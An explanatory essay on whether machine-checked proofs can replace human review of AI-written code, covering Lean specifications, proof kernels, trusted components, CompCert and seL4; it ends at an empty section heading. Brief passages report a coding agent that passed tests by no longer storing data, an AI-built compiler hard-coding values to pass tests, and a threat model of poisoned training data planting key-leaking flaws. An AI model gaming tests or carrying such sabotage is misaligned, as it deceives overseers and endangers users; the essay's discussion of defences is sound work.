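# Can machine-checked correctness replace human understanding in overseeing what AI produces?

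## What does a machine check when it checks a proof?

In formal verification, a computer checks every step of a proof that a program does what a precise description requires, or that a theorem follows from the axioms of mathematics. For most of the field's history people wrote these proofs, but AI systems now write many of them, and often the programs too, at lengths that nobody can read. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude models turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of checkable code in 11 days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. It was about 17 million lines long and came without a paper that a person could read. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports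 that outside experts certified the code the next day.

They did so without following the argument. People now face the same situation when they must decide whether to accept an artifact, meaning a finished program or proof that an AI produces. Whether they can reasonably accept it without reading it depends on exactly what the machine has checked.

### A specification for sorting

A specification states precisely, in a formal language, what a program must do or what a theorem says. According to a textbook from the Lean project, to verify software one first describes it in mathematical terms, and the claim that it works then becomes a theorem like any other.

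Suppose a program has to sort a clinic's waiting list, where each record holds a patient's name and an urgency grade, with 1 the most urgent. An obvious specification is that the output must be in ascending order of grade, but a program that always returns an empty list meets it, because an empty list has no two records out of order. The University of Washington lecture slide *Another classic mis-specification* gives another example, a loop that overwrites the array with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, which leaves the array in order but destroys the data.

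What's missing is the condition that the output is a rearrangement of the input, with the same records in it, each the same number of times. This condition is too weak by itself, since a program that returns the list untouched satisfies it. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a textbook chapter, therefore defines a correct sort by both conditions together. The course notes *Specifications in Practice* write the same definition in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. Adapted from plain numbers to the clinic's records, it looks like this:

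```lean
structure Record where
  name : String
  key  : Nat

def CorrectSort (sort : List Record → List Record) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs : List Record,
    List.Pairwise (fun a b : Record => a.key ≤ b.key) (sort xs) ∧
    List.Perm (sort xs) xs
```

The sign ∀ means "for every" and ∧ means "and", so the formula means that, for every list of records, each record in the output has a key no greater than the keys of those after it, and the output is a permutation of the input.

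Now suppose that Ana (grade 2), Ben (grade 1) and Chloe (grade 2) arrive in that order. The definition allows both Ben, Ana, Chloe and Ben, Chloe, Ana, even though the second puts Chloe ahead of Ana, who arrived first. If the list held only the grades, the two outputs would be identical. A sort that leaves ties in their original order is "stable". Stability requires a third condition, that if one record comes before another in the input and its key is no greater, it also comes before the other in the output. Lean's *Init.Data.List.Sort.Lemmas*, part of the language's standard library, has separate theorems for order, rearrangement and stability. Together, the three conditions allow only one output for any given input.

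Here is a program for the job:

```lean
def place (r : Record) : List Record → List Record
  | []     => [r]
  | h :: t => if r.key ≤ h.key then r :: h :: t else h :: place r t

def sortByKey : List Record → List Record
  | []     => []
  | h :: t => place h (sortByKey t)
```

The sort works from the back of the list, putting each record in front of the first one whose key is at least as large. If `≤` is changed to `<` in `place`, each record goes after those with the same key instead, so Chloe ends up ahead of Ana. Both versions satisfy `CorrectSort`. A checker that accepts a proof for one will also accept a proof for the other, and is right to, because `CorrectSort` doesn't specify the order of ties.

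### From proof to kernel

The claim that the program is correct takes one line, `theorem sortByKey_correct : CorrectSort sortByKey`, and a proof must follow it. *Specifications in Practice* goes through the argument for a sort of this kind. First, placing a record into an ordered list must leave the list ordered. If the new key is no greater than the first key in the list, the record goes to the front, and its key is also no greater than the others because the list was already ordered. Otherwise the old first record stays where it is, and its key is smaller than the new one. Second, placing a record must add that record and lose none. Both facts then extend to lists of every length by induction, because the program handles the empty list correctly, and if it handles some list correctly, it also handles that list with one more record at the front.

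A proof assistant is a program in which people, or AI systems, write statements and proofs like these so that a machine can check them. AI developers mostly use Lean, but there are others, such as Rocq and Isabelle. Almost all users leave the routine parts of a proof to small programs called tactics. The result is a proof term, which is one long expression in a minimal core language. The kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, accepts or rejects this term.

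Lean checks a proof by checking types. Every expression in Lean has a type. For example, the number 10 has the type "natural number". A statement is also a type, and its proofs are the values of that type. To check a proof, Lean therefore checks that it has the type given by the statement, much as a programming language checks types to stop someone from multiplying a number by a name.

The oldest rule of logic makes a good example. From "if P then Q" and "P", one may conclude "Q". The lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* prove it by applying a function to an argument, which takes one line of Lean:

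```lean
theorem detach (P Q : Prop) (f : P → Q) (p : P) : Q := f p
```

Suppose `f` is a proof of "if P then Q" and `p` is a proof of P. Lean treats `f` as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes how the kernel checks `f p`. It confirms that `f` has a function type, then compares the type of `p` with the type that `f` takes as input. If they match, `f p` has type Q; if they don't, the kernel reports an error and the proof fails. For example, if P is "this list is in order" and Q is "its first record has the lowest key", the kernel rejects an attempt to apply `f` to a proof that the list is non-empty.

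Lean's core language has only ten kinds of expression, and the kernel goes through a term of any size piece by piece until it has worked out a type for the whole term. That type is the statement the term proves. The kernel then compares it with the statement the author claimed to prove. This can involve some calculation, since two statements may be written differently but turn out to be the same once the kernel unfolds their definitions.

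The kernel applies the same rules whether a student, a tactic or a language model produced the term, and whether they did so by insight or luck. *Type Checking in Lean 4* quotes the computer scientist Adam Chlipala on the benefit: "we can ignore the possibility of bugs during search". The Rocq manual describes the same division between searching for a proof and checking it, and gives its usual name, the de Bruijn criterion. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes another classic way to get a similar effect, in which the system represents theorems as protected data that only a few trusted functions can create, so every tactic has to use those functions.

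Besides supplying a proof term, a proof file can run arbitrary code while Lean builds it. That code could change how a statement reads or let a theorem bypass the kernel, so the Lean reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones. For these cases, the manual recommends a tool called comparator, which builds the proof in a sandbox and then checks it, outside the sandbox, against a trusted copy of the statement.

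### Why checking is easier than finding

A finished proof term already contains every choice its author had to make. If a proof has twenty steps with ten plausible moves at each, a blind search has 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences to explore, but a checker only has to verify the twenty steps it is given. Good mathematicians and good AI systems don't search blindly, but finding a proof is still much harder than checking one. The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859, and Alpöge spent months guiding Claude to the proof, which then took a day to certify.

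Checking a proof by machine can still require a powerful computer. On his blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes trying to compile the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the result until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He needed more hardware, but he didn't have to read the 13 million lines himself.

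### Testing samples, proof covers

People trust most software because programmers have tested it by running it on chosen inputs and checking the output. AdaCore's *I can’t believe that I can prove that it can sort* (2022) shows how testing differs from proof, using a sorting routine that one of its authors, Lionel, wrote as a beginner. Lionel tested it on one array of five numbers, and it worked. On a typical machine each number can take 2<sup>31</sup> values, so the test covered one of 2<sup>155</sup> (about 5 × 10<sup>46</sup>) possible arrays of five.

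Lionel then wrote the condition that each element is no greater than the next, and gave it to GNATprove, a tool that tries to prove such conditions automatically. It proved the condition for all arrays of five elements but failed for arrays of ten, even after three minutes at its highest setting. The tool had been writing out every pass of the loops, which becomes infeasible as arrays grow. His co-author Yannick got a proof for arrays of any length by supplying loop invariants, which are facts that hold on every pass, such as "the array is in order up to position I". An invariant serves the same purpose as induction in the Lean proof, because one argument about a single pass applies to all of them.

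Tests were still useful. Yannick ran the program with his first invariants switched on as checks and found that they were wrong. The proof shows only that the output is in ascending order, not that it is a rearrangement of the input. The two authors judged a formal proof of the rearrangement to be more trouble than it was worth, because anyone can see that the code only ever swaps two elements. That seems sensible for ten lines of code, but it leaves half of the specification checked only by a human reader, which isn't an option for code that nobody reads.

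### What one still has to trust

The trusted computing base is everything that has to work correctly for a guarantee to hold but is not itself proved correct. For a theorem in Lean, the list is fairly short. *Type Checking in Lean 4* reproduces a version by Mario Carneiro, who wrote one of the alternative checkers: Lean's logic must be sound, the checker must implement it properly, and the hardware and operating system must run the checker faithfully. Checkers have bugs, so careful users run several written by different people. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, counts 36 checkers in one public collection.

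Running the sort requires trusting more software than proving a theorem about it. The user must also trust the Lean compiler, which translates the program into C, and a second compiler, which turns the C into machine code. According to Lean's *Init.Data.List.Sort.Basic*, the library's theorems describe a simple merge sort meant for reasoning, which Lean replaces at run time with a faster one. A proof shows that the two are equivalent. The user must also trust any substitution that lacks such a proof.

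Engineers can partly choose which components they have to trust. A 2026 talk from the Lean project describes SampCert, software that Amazon uses to protect people's privacy by adding calibrated random noise to data. Its developers translate their verified code with their own tool instead of the Lean compiler, so they have to trust that tool but not the compiler.

The verification boundary separates the parts of a system that a proof covers from the parts it doesn't. At the clinic, the proof covers `sortByKey` but not the code that fetches records from the database, the screen that displays them, or the receptionist who types in the grades. If the database code loses Ben's record before sorting begins, the theorem is still true, but Ben won't be seen. A test of the whole system has an advantage here because it runs everything on both sides of the boundary, though only for the inputs somebody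 thought to try.

### What "understanding" can mean, and what an overseer wants

People who worry that nobody understands AI-written code can mean several things. The most literal is that nobody has read every line. Reading the Riemann proof at one line per second, without sleep, would take 197 days.

Checking a proof is different from understanding why something works, and reading an explanation doesn't guarantee that understanding. Yannick had read a published explanation of the sorting routine and thought he understood it. He still had to work it out with pen and paper to find his invariants, and the first ones he wrote down failed when he ran the program. He concluded that "Proof requires us to understand why it works". That was true for him in 2022, when a person had to supply the missing idea. Once an AI supplies it, a finished proof is no longer evidence that any person has understood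 anything. Even before that, a proof was imperfect evidence of understanding. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a machine-checked proof of a theorem of his that he had lingering doubts about. According to the Lean talk, the team that produced one did so "without fully understanding the proof".

A third sense is being able to predict what the artifact will do. A good specification can stand in for the code here. Anyone who knows the three conditions for a stable sort can predict the order of the clinic's list without looking at `sortByKey`, but they can't predict how long the sort will take. Lionel once gave his routine two million entries, and after a night at full load it had made almost no progress.

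Lastly, understanding can mean being able to change the system. If the clinic decides that children should go first within each grade, someone has to know which line to change and which parts of the proof will then fail.

When a competent colleague reviews a short program by reading it, she tends to do all of this at once, and also notices if the program solves the wrong problem. Machine checking pulls these jobs apart. Someone responsible for an artifact may want five things, and the kernel's verdict speaks directly only to the first:

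1. The artifact meets its specification. `sortByKey` returns every record, in order of grade.
2. The specification matches the intent. The clinic wanted ties settled by order of arrival, and `CorrectSort` leaves them open. *Software Foundations* is blunt that no proof can establish this match, because the intent is an informal requirement in somebody's mind.
3. Nothing unwanted happens besides. A sort that runs all night, or leaves patients' names in memory where another program can find them, may still satisfy every condition in the specification.
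4. People understand why it works. Of the Riemann proof, Torres writes that the checks establish that the code proves the statement and "do not explain the proof".
5. People can change it, when the clinic's rules change or when someone finds a fault on the far side of the verification boundary.

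## Why would anyone let proofs take over from human review?

In most software teams, a colleague reads each change to the code before it goes into the product. Mathematicians similarly referee each other's papers. AI now produces more than these reviewers can read, and some computer scientists want to replace their review with proofs.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues from cost. His example of what proofs used to cost is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that its developers proved correct. They needed 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof in Isabelle for 8,700 lines of C, or half a day's work per line of code. Kleppmann guesses that only a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs. For most software, bugs have cost less than proofs would have, and users often bear the cost of the bugs.

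Language models change this because they can write the proofs. They also make things up, which can mislead readers of a report but does little harm in a proof beyond wasting computing time, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would therefore rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. Programmers could then stop looking at generated code, just as they don't look at the machine code a compiler generates.

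Proofs can take over from human review only if the AI can't change what it has to prove. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover from Amazon Web Services that freezes the statement to be proved before it starts searching for a proof. Comparator, the tool the Lean manual recommends for unreviewed AI proofs, then rejects any proof that uses an unapproved axiom or contains `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

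### More code than anyone can read

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues that AI produces more code than people can review. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), he cites a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for less than $20,000. Reading it once at 200 lines an hour would take one person about three months of full-time work. De Moura also thinks that people stop reviewing carefully when AI code is good enough most of the time. He quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said that he accepts every change without reading it, though Karpathy is more careful with code he cares about.

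De Moura's other worry is sabotage. Someone who poisons a model's training data could slip subtle flaws into every program the model writes or edits, and could study the tests to find flaws the tests would miss. He imagines an AI rewriting a library that encrypts web connections. The new code passes every test, but one of its branches depends on bits of the secret key, so an attacker who times the code can learn something about the key. Reviewers are unlikely to notice this. But if the specification requires that running time never depend on the key, the proof will fail, because the new code's running time does depend on it. If the specification requires only that the library encrypt and decrypt correctly, the flawed code can still meet it.

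De Moura also wants the checker to be independent of the company that sells the AI, so that the company isn't checking its own product. He has a stake in this too, as he is a vice president at Amazon Web Services and chief architect of the organisation that develops Lean, according to *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026).

### What human reviewers catch

De Moura cites Heartbleed as an example of failed review. This bug in the encryption library OpenSSL survived two years of code review and exposed the private communications of millions of people. One famous bug is weak evidence about reviewers in general, and the share of bugs that reviewers catch is hard to measure because nobody can count the bugs that everyone has missed.

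Experiments avoid this problem by planting the bug. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) summarises one in which developers reviewed a change containing a common and easily spotted vulnerability, and often missed it. When the experimenters told other developers that the change contained a vulnerability, a significant portion found it, which suggests that the first group missed it more from inattention than from lack of skill.

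Records of real reviews give a similar impression. In two large open-source projects, OpenStack and Qt, fewer than 1% of review comments dealt with security defects, according to *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023), though there may have been few such defects to find. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) has a better design, since it compares reviews of Google's Chromium OS that caught a security defect with reviews that let one through. There were 516 of the first kind and 374 of the second, according to *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024). The researchers chose the two groups for comparison, so these numbers don't give a detection rate. But reviewers were more likely to catch the defect when a review lasted longer, and less likely when the change touched more directories. If AI sends them more and larger changes, they will have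 less time for each one, and each will touch more directories.

People depend on a lot of code they never review. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on the website of Imperial College London's computing department, points out that developers rarely read the libraries they install, relying instead on a short description and many unwritten assumptions.

Referees in mathematics don't check every step. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky as saying that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust the author and it looks like arguments they know to be correct. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports that an AI system called Theo exposed a gap in a published proof while formalising results from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

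*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared over 500,000 code samples and found more high-risk security vulnerabilities in the AI's code than in people's, although the models it studied are now old. *Between the Commits* (2026) looks at a codebase that AI wrote entirely. About 4% of the steps in which Claude generated code produced an error in the program, and about 8% produced an error in the tests. These are only four and eight cases, but they are a reason not to rely on tests written by the same AI that wrote the code.

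A second AI could review the code, but in the experiments in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of the bugs, depending on how much knowledge of the field it took to spot them. The hard ones broke a convention that nobody could infer from the code, such as how insurers divide a yearly premium by days. A proof wouldn't catch such a bug either unless somebody had put the convention into the specification. But once it's there, a checker will apply it every time, while a tired reviewer might not.

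### The falling price of proof

In December 2025, Kleppmann expected AI to write proofs without expert help within a few years. By October 2026, it could do so for most of the standard test problems. When VERINA, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, came out in 2025, the best result on its proofs was 4.9%. Amazon's prover has now settled all 189, by proving each statement or proving it false. It also settled 597 of the 600 tasks in NTP4VC, which come from industrial software. The best specialised prover in the NTP4VC paper, from earlier in 2026, had reached 3%. Ganguly and colleagues got the Amazon results with an off-the-shelf Anthropic model and no extra training.

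They then built a harder test from short Rust programs, translated into Lean with all the details of machine arithmetic and memory. Given half an hour for each statement, the prover succeeded on 1,054 out of 2,000. One 67-line program sorts the numbers in even positions in ascending order and those in odd positions in descending order. The accepted proof is 336 lines long and guarantees only that the program finishes without an error and returns a list of the right length. For a 66-line merge sort, the prover couldn't even prove that the program always finishes.

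The choice of tool also affects how often AI models succeed. In Dafny, a language whose checker finds much of the proof automatically, an earlier set of models solved 82% of the tasks in one benchmark, compared with 27% in Lean. A task counted as solved if any of the models solved it (*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, 2026).

AI has also begun to verify software that people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in work with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 ways of calling the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and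 of Linux. They show that the program exits normally, without a crash or a memory error.

The proofs came to about 180 million lines. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), that is some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The seL4 team wrote 23 lines of proof per line of C. The units differ, but verification clearly takes less human effort now because people no longer have to write the proofs, not because the proofs are shorter. The work also found hundreds of bugs that years of automated testing with random inputs had missed.

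Gloeckle and colleagues had AI agents translate a graduate mathematics textbook of more than 500 pages, including its proofs, into Lean. This took a week and cost about $100,000, or around $200 a page and $300 for each of the book's 340 main theorems and definitions. They estimate that a team of human experts would have cost as much or more. For problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, *Beyond the Library* gives an average cost of about $5 per machine-checked proof. The Next Web reports that Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, a task for which a mathematician had a five-year grant.

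### What would be left to read

If machines write and check the proofs, people still have to make sure that the machines proved the right thing. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, describes this as letting the verifier check the answer while the human checks the question, and warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof. Fermat's Last Theorem shows this division of labour at its best. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> = c<sup>n</sup> when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) counts 29,500 intermediate theorems in Claude's proof, but to know what it proves, a reader only has to compare one short statement in Lean with the theorem as stated here.

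For proofs to replace human review in general, the specification must be shorter than the artifact, be readable by people, and cover what they care about.

How short a specification can be depends on the subject. `CorrectSort`, the definition of a correct sort for the clinic's waiting list, takes four lines and the program takes six, so the clinic saves almost no reading by checking the definition. A fast industrial sorting routine might have hundreds of lines and satisfy the same four-line definition. But *The Specification Spectrum* argues that for a messy real-world application, the specification is often longer than the program and harder to write. Tax software is probably like this, because most of the program is tax rules, and the specification would have to restate them all.

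Even a short specification can be hard to read. Kleppmann accepts that reading one takes expertise, and both he and de Moura suggest that AI could translate specifications into plain language. Kleppmann thinks the risk of losing something in translation is manageable. He may be right, but readers would then be trusting an AI's account of the one document they were supposed to check for themselves.

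In some projects, people neither write nor check the specifications. Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, describes a system in which AI agents study a codebase, write the specifications and then prove them. It produced more than 1,200 theorems about three real codebases and found bugs in a drone autopilot. The system is a good way to find bugs, but it isn't yet a substitute for review, because no person has confirmed that the theorems describe what the autopilot should do. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at the verification company Runtime Verification, are enthusiastic about using AI-written proofs to find bugs, but say that a fully automatic run doesn't yet show whether the code is correct.

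Coverage is the weakest of the three premises. Anyone can understand the specification "It doesn't crash", and it suits every library, but a library that returns wrong answers without crashing satisfies it. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The change passed the tests, and it would also have passed a proof whose specification didn't mention storage.

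*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program can pass verification without any check that its result is correct. The researchers reran an existing method for getting a model to write Dafny programs, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the answers to a standard set of problems. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be, so Dafny had confirmed little more than that they were well formed and would finish. The example in the method's prompt also lacked such a statement, so the model was roughly following the example. The researchers' own system ties every proof to a separate specification, but 11% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests on one set of problems and 15% on another. Faulty tests or a bad translation might explain some of those failures, and specifications that described the wrong behavior could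 explain the rest.

### The comparison with machine code

Kleppmann's comparison is attractive because programmers leave machine code unread, and this rarely causes them problems. Most have no proof that their compiler is correct. They trust it because millions of other programs have gone through it, so somebody has probably already run into its worst faults. The compiler also follows fixed rules, and the source code that the programmer reads determines almost everything about the program's output.

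An AI that writes code doesn't have this record. It may answer the same request differently on different days, and de Moura says that the C compiler built by Anthropic's agents contains fixed values only to pass its tests. But with a proof, nobody needs to trust the AI. They rely instead on the kernel, which has fixed rules and many users, and which checks each program's proof separately. An ordinary compiler doesn't check its own output this way. In this respect, people have better reason to trust a proved program than most machine code.

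The comparison is weaker for what people read. Source code determines the output for every input, while a specification can leave some outputs open, as `CorrectSort` does when two patients have the same grade. A programmer can also run her source code and see whether she likes the result, but she can't run `CorrectSort` to get a sorted list. The two are more alike on running time, which source code doesn't usually determine either, and programmers have learned to live with that.

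De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification, which would close much of the gap. A person writes it together with an AI, and the AI then writes a fast version and proves that both give the same output. This is the plan for the compression library lean-zip. At the clinic, the six lines of `sortByKey` could be the specification. They put Ana ahead of Chloe, who has the same grade but arrived later, so any faster sort proved equivalent must do the same. A person could read just those six lines, much as a programmer reads source code and leaves the rest to the compiler. This approach suits tasks like sorting and compression, where the fast version is complicated and the slow one is simple. It would help less with a booking system for the whole clinic, because most of the code would be the clinic's own rules, and the simple version would need nearly all of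 them.

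## What do verified compilers and operating systems guarantee, and how have they held up?

A verified compiler comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program allows, whereas an ordinary compiler has only its track record. The best-known example is CompCert, which compiles a large part of the C language. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* explains how he and his colleagues at the French research institute INRIA proved it correct.

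### Proving a compiler correct

Before a proof assistant can check that a compiled program does the same thing as the C original, it needs a definition of what each program does. Leroy's team therefore wrote formal rules for C and for the assembly language (machine code in readable form) of the PowerPC, a processor popular in aircraft. Under these rules, a program's observable behaviour is whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong", for example by reading past the end of an array, together with everything it exchanges with the outside world, such as the lines it prints. The contents of memory during the run don't count, so the compiler can rearrange them.

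It would be too strict to require that both programs have exactly the same behaviours. C often leaves open the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression, and the compiler has to pick one. The compiler may also drop a division whose result the program never uses. If that was a division by zero, the source program crashes and the compiled one doesn't. So the theorem runs in one direction only. If the compiler turns a source program S into a compiled program T, then:

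> S is safe ⟹ for every behaviour B, if T can have behaviour B, so can S

A source program S is "safe" if no possible run of it goes wrong. The compiler's guarantee is a case of refinement, which means that every behaviour of a concrete program is one that its abstract specification allows. Here the source program is the specification for the compiled program.

The theorem applies only when the compiler produces a program. As Leroy points out, a compiler that rejects every program would satisfy it, much as a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the half of the definition of sorting that requires the output to be in order.

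CompCert translates C to assembly in 14 passes, through eight intermediate languages. Each pass does a small job, such as replacing C's various loops with one simple kind, and has its own proof by a method called simulation. The team first defines when a state of the program before the pass matches a state of the program after it. They prove that the two programs start in matching states. Then they prove that whenever the first program takes a step, the second can take steps that have the same observable effect and end in a matching state. By induction, the two programs keep matching for the whole run.

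The difficulty lies in defining a match. One pass assigns a program's variables to the processor's registers, of which there are only a few. Take these three lines:

```
t1 = a + b
t2 = t1 * 2
print t2
```

The program never reads `t1` after the second line, so `t1` and `t2` can share a register. If `a` is 3 and `b` is 4, then after the second line `t1` is 7, `t2` is 14, and the shared register holds 14. Leroy's definition of a match requires a variable to equal its register only if the program may still read that variable. After the second line that means `t2`, which does equal its register. If the definition required this of every variable, the proof would fail, because one register can't hold both 7 and 14.

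Deciding which variables should share a register is hard, and Leroy's team didn't verify the code that does it. Instead, they wrote and verified a small checker that tests each solution for conflicts and stops compilation if it finds one. As when a proof assistant's kernel checks a proof, checking the answer is easier than verifying the method that found it.

The simulations show that the compiled program can do what the source program does, while the theorem states the converse, that the source program allows whatever the compiled program does. In this version of CompCert the two are equivalent, because the formal rules fix the order of evaluation and leave each program only one behaviour for given inputs. The 14 results then combine into one. If the first program allows every behaviour of the second, and the second allows every behaviour of the third, then the first allows every behaviour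 of the third, and so on down to assembly.

The first version took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, which was then called Coq. The compiler made up 14% of those lines, and proof made up 76%. On a small set of benchmarks, the programs it compiled ran 12% slower than those compiled by GCC, a widely used free compiler, at its second optimisation level.

### Unsafe programs and unverified parts

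The condition that S is safe excludes a lot of real C code. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports that the 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, for which it places no requirements on the compiler. In one case the paper describes, programmers tidying up some code introduced a shift of a 32-bit number by 32 places, which is undefined. As a result, the compiler turned a security check into an instruction that did nothing.

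CompCert gives a fixed meaning to some operations that C leaves undefined, such as arithmetic that overflows. It treats others, such as reading past the end of an array, as going wrong. If a program can go wrong, Leroy's theorem gives no guarantee about the compiled version. The current theorem is slightly stronger. According to *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the compiled program must match the source until the source goes wrong, and can differ only after that. Under either theorem, somebody has to show separately that the source program cannot go wrong.

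Leroy lists what his users still had to trust:

- the formal rules for C and for assembly
- the parser that reads the C file, and the assembler and linker that turn assembly into an executable file
- the software that turned the compiler's Rocq code into a program they could run
- Rocq itself.

He worried least about Rocq. He thought the rules were perhaps the most delicate part, because no proof can show that they match the C standard and what programmers expect.

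CakeML, a verified compiler for a functional language in the ML family, shortens this list. Its developers ran the compiler on its own source code inside the proof assistant HOL4, which produced machine code for the compiler and a theorem that this code does what the verified compiler does. They therefore didn't have to trust another compiler to build it. The proof also covers the parser and extends past assembly to the bytes that the processor runs. Users still have to trust HOL4, the formal model of the processor, and the code that connects a program to the operating system.

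### seL4, from specification to binary

An operating-system kernel has full control of the hardware, so a single fault in it can undermine every program on the machine. seL4, Kleppmann's example of how much work proofs used to take, is a small kernel written in C and 600 lines of assembly. In 2009 its developers finished proving that the C code does what their specification describes. To their knowledge, this was the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel.

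Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe three layers in *seL4*. The first, an abstract specification, describes what each operation does but leaves some choices open. For example, it allows seL4 to run any ready task next. The second is an executable model, which the team translated automatically from a Haskell prototype. It requires seL4 to run the ready task with the highest priority, and tasks of equal priority take turns. The third layer, the C code, implements the same rule with queues and pointers. One proof shows that the model refines the specification and another that the C code refines the model, so the C code refines the specification.

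In the first of these proofs, matching up the two layers took about a fifth of the effort. The rest went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are facts about seL4's data that every operation has to preserve. For example, a reference in use always points to an object of the right type.

If the proof's assumptions hold, seL4 never crashes or gets stuck in an infinite loop, and malformed requests from the programs running on it can't subvert it. The proof doesn't depend on how those programs behave, so these guarantees hold even if the programs are buggy or malicious. This makes seL4 attractive for running software that nobody has read.

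The 2009 seL4 proof stopped at the C code, so its users had to trust GCC to compile it correctly. *Verification of the GCC-generated binary of the seL4 microkernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2018) describes how to avoid trusting GCC without verifying it. An automatic tool proves that the binary GCC produced does what the C code does. The tool works for some types of processor and certain compiler settings.

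The proof took 20 person-years, of which 11 went into the proof for seL4 itself and the rest into research and tools. Designing and writing seL4 took 2.2 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the project, estimates that the proof's 200,000 lines would fill 3,500 printed pages. By 2018, the proofs had grown to over 500,000 lines.

The assumptions fit on one page. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, users have to trust the following:

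- The remaining assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on ARM processors).
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, starts seL4 in the right state.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and seL4 manages its caches properly.
- The developers were right about how seL4's own memory behaves, which they argued partly by hand.
- No device with direct access to memory overwrites seL4.
- For the separate proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every route by which they could. The developers know that this is false, since it leaves out timing.

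### Six CPU-years of random programs

Yang and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs. Csmith avoids undefined behaviour, so each program has only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the outputs. If one compiler's executable gave a different output from the majority, that compiler probably had a bug.

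In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, another widely used free compiler. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC compiled a comparison of 1 with 255 incorrectly, treating 1 as the larger number.

CompCert had bugs too. Six were in its front end, which ran before the verified part. One of these made the compiled code evaluate "−1 is at most x" as false, even though x could only be 0 or 1. Two other bugs came from the formal model of the PowerPC, which omitted the limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. As a result, CompCert produced instructions with numbers that didn't fit, and the assembler rejected them. There were also a handful of crashes. Partly because of these bug reports, Leroy extended the verified part to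 cover more of the front end.

Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in the middle of CompCert, where the proof applied and where the other compilers had many of their bugs. By early 2011, after about six CPU-years of testing, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith couldn't find any wrong-code bugs.

CompCert is simpler than GCC and LLVM and performs fewer optimisations, so it has fewer places for bugs, which probably explains part of the difference. But Csmith also found 4 bugs in GCC and 19 in LLVM that appeared with optimisation switched off. Csmith's programs at the time contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so they didn't test how CompCert handles those.

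Ordinary compilers can also get much better through testing, but the testing has to be repeated because new code brings new bugs. In a separate experiment with a million random programs, LLVM's rate of wrong code rose from 0.2% to 7.5% over two versions. Four versions later, in version 2.8, it had fallen to 0.0002%, after LLVM's developers had fixed many of the reported bugs.

seL4's record is similar. Before the team started verifying the C code in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects. Klein and colleagues report that verification then found another 144. Most were simple mistakes, such as typos or a misreading of the specification, but many could have crashed seL4 or created a security hole. In one place the code tested for the wrong value to find out whether a device needed attention.

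seL4's developers report no functional correctness defects in the verified code since 2009, after more than 15 years of testing and use. They have found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code. This is impressive, though it comes from the project itself and counts only departures from the specification. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic might describe the proof as showing that the code has "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". They answer that the specification is a third of the size of the C code in the same notation, and easier to reason about.

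### AI-written compilers with and without proofs

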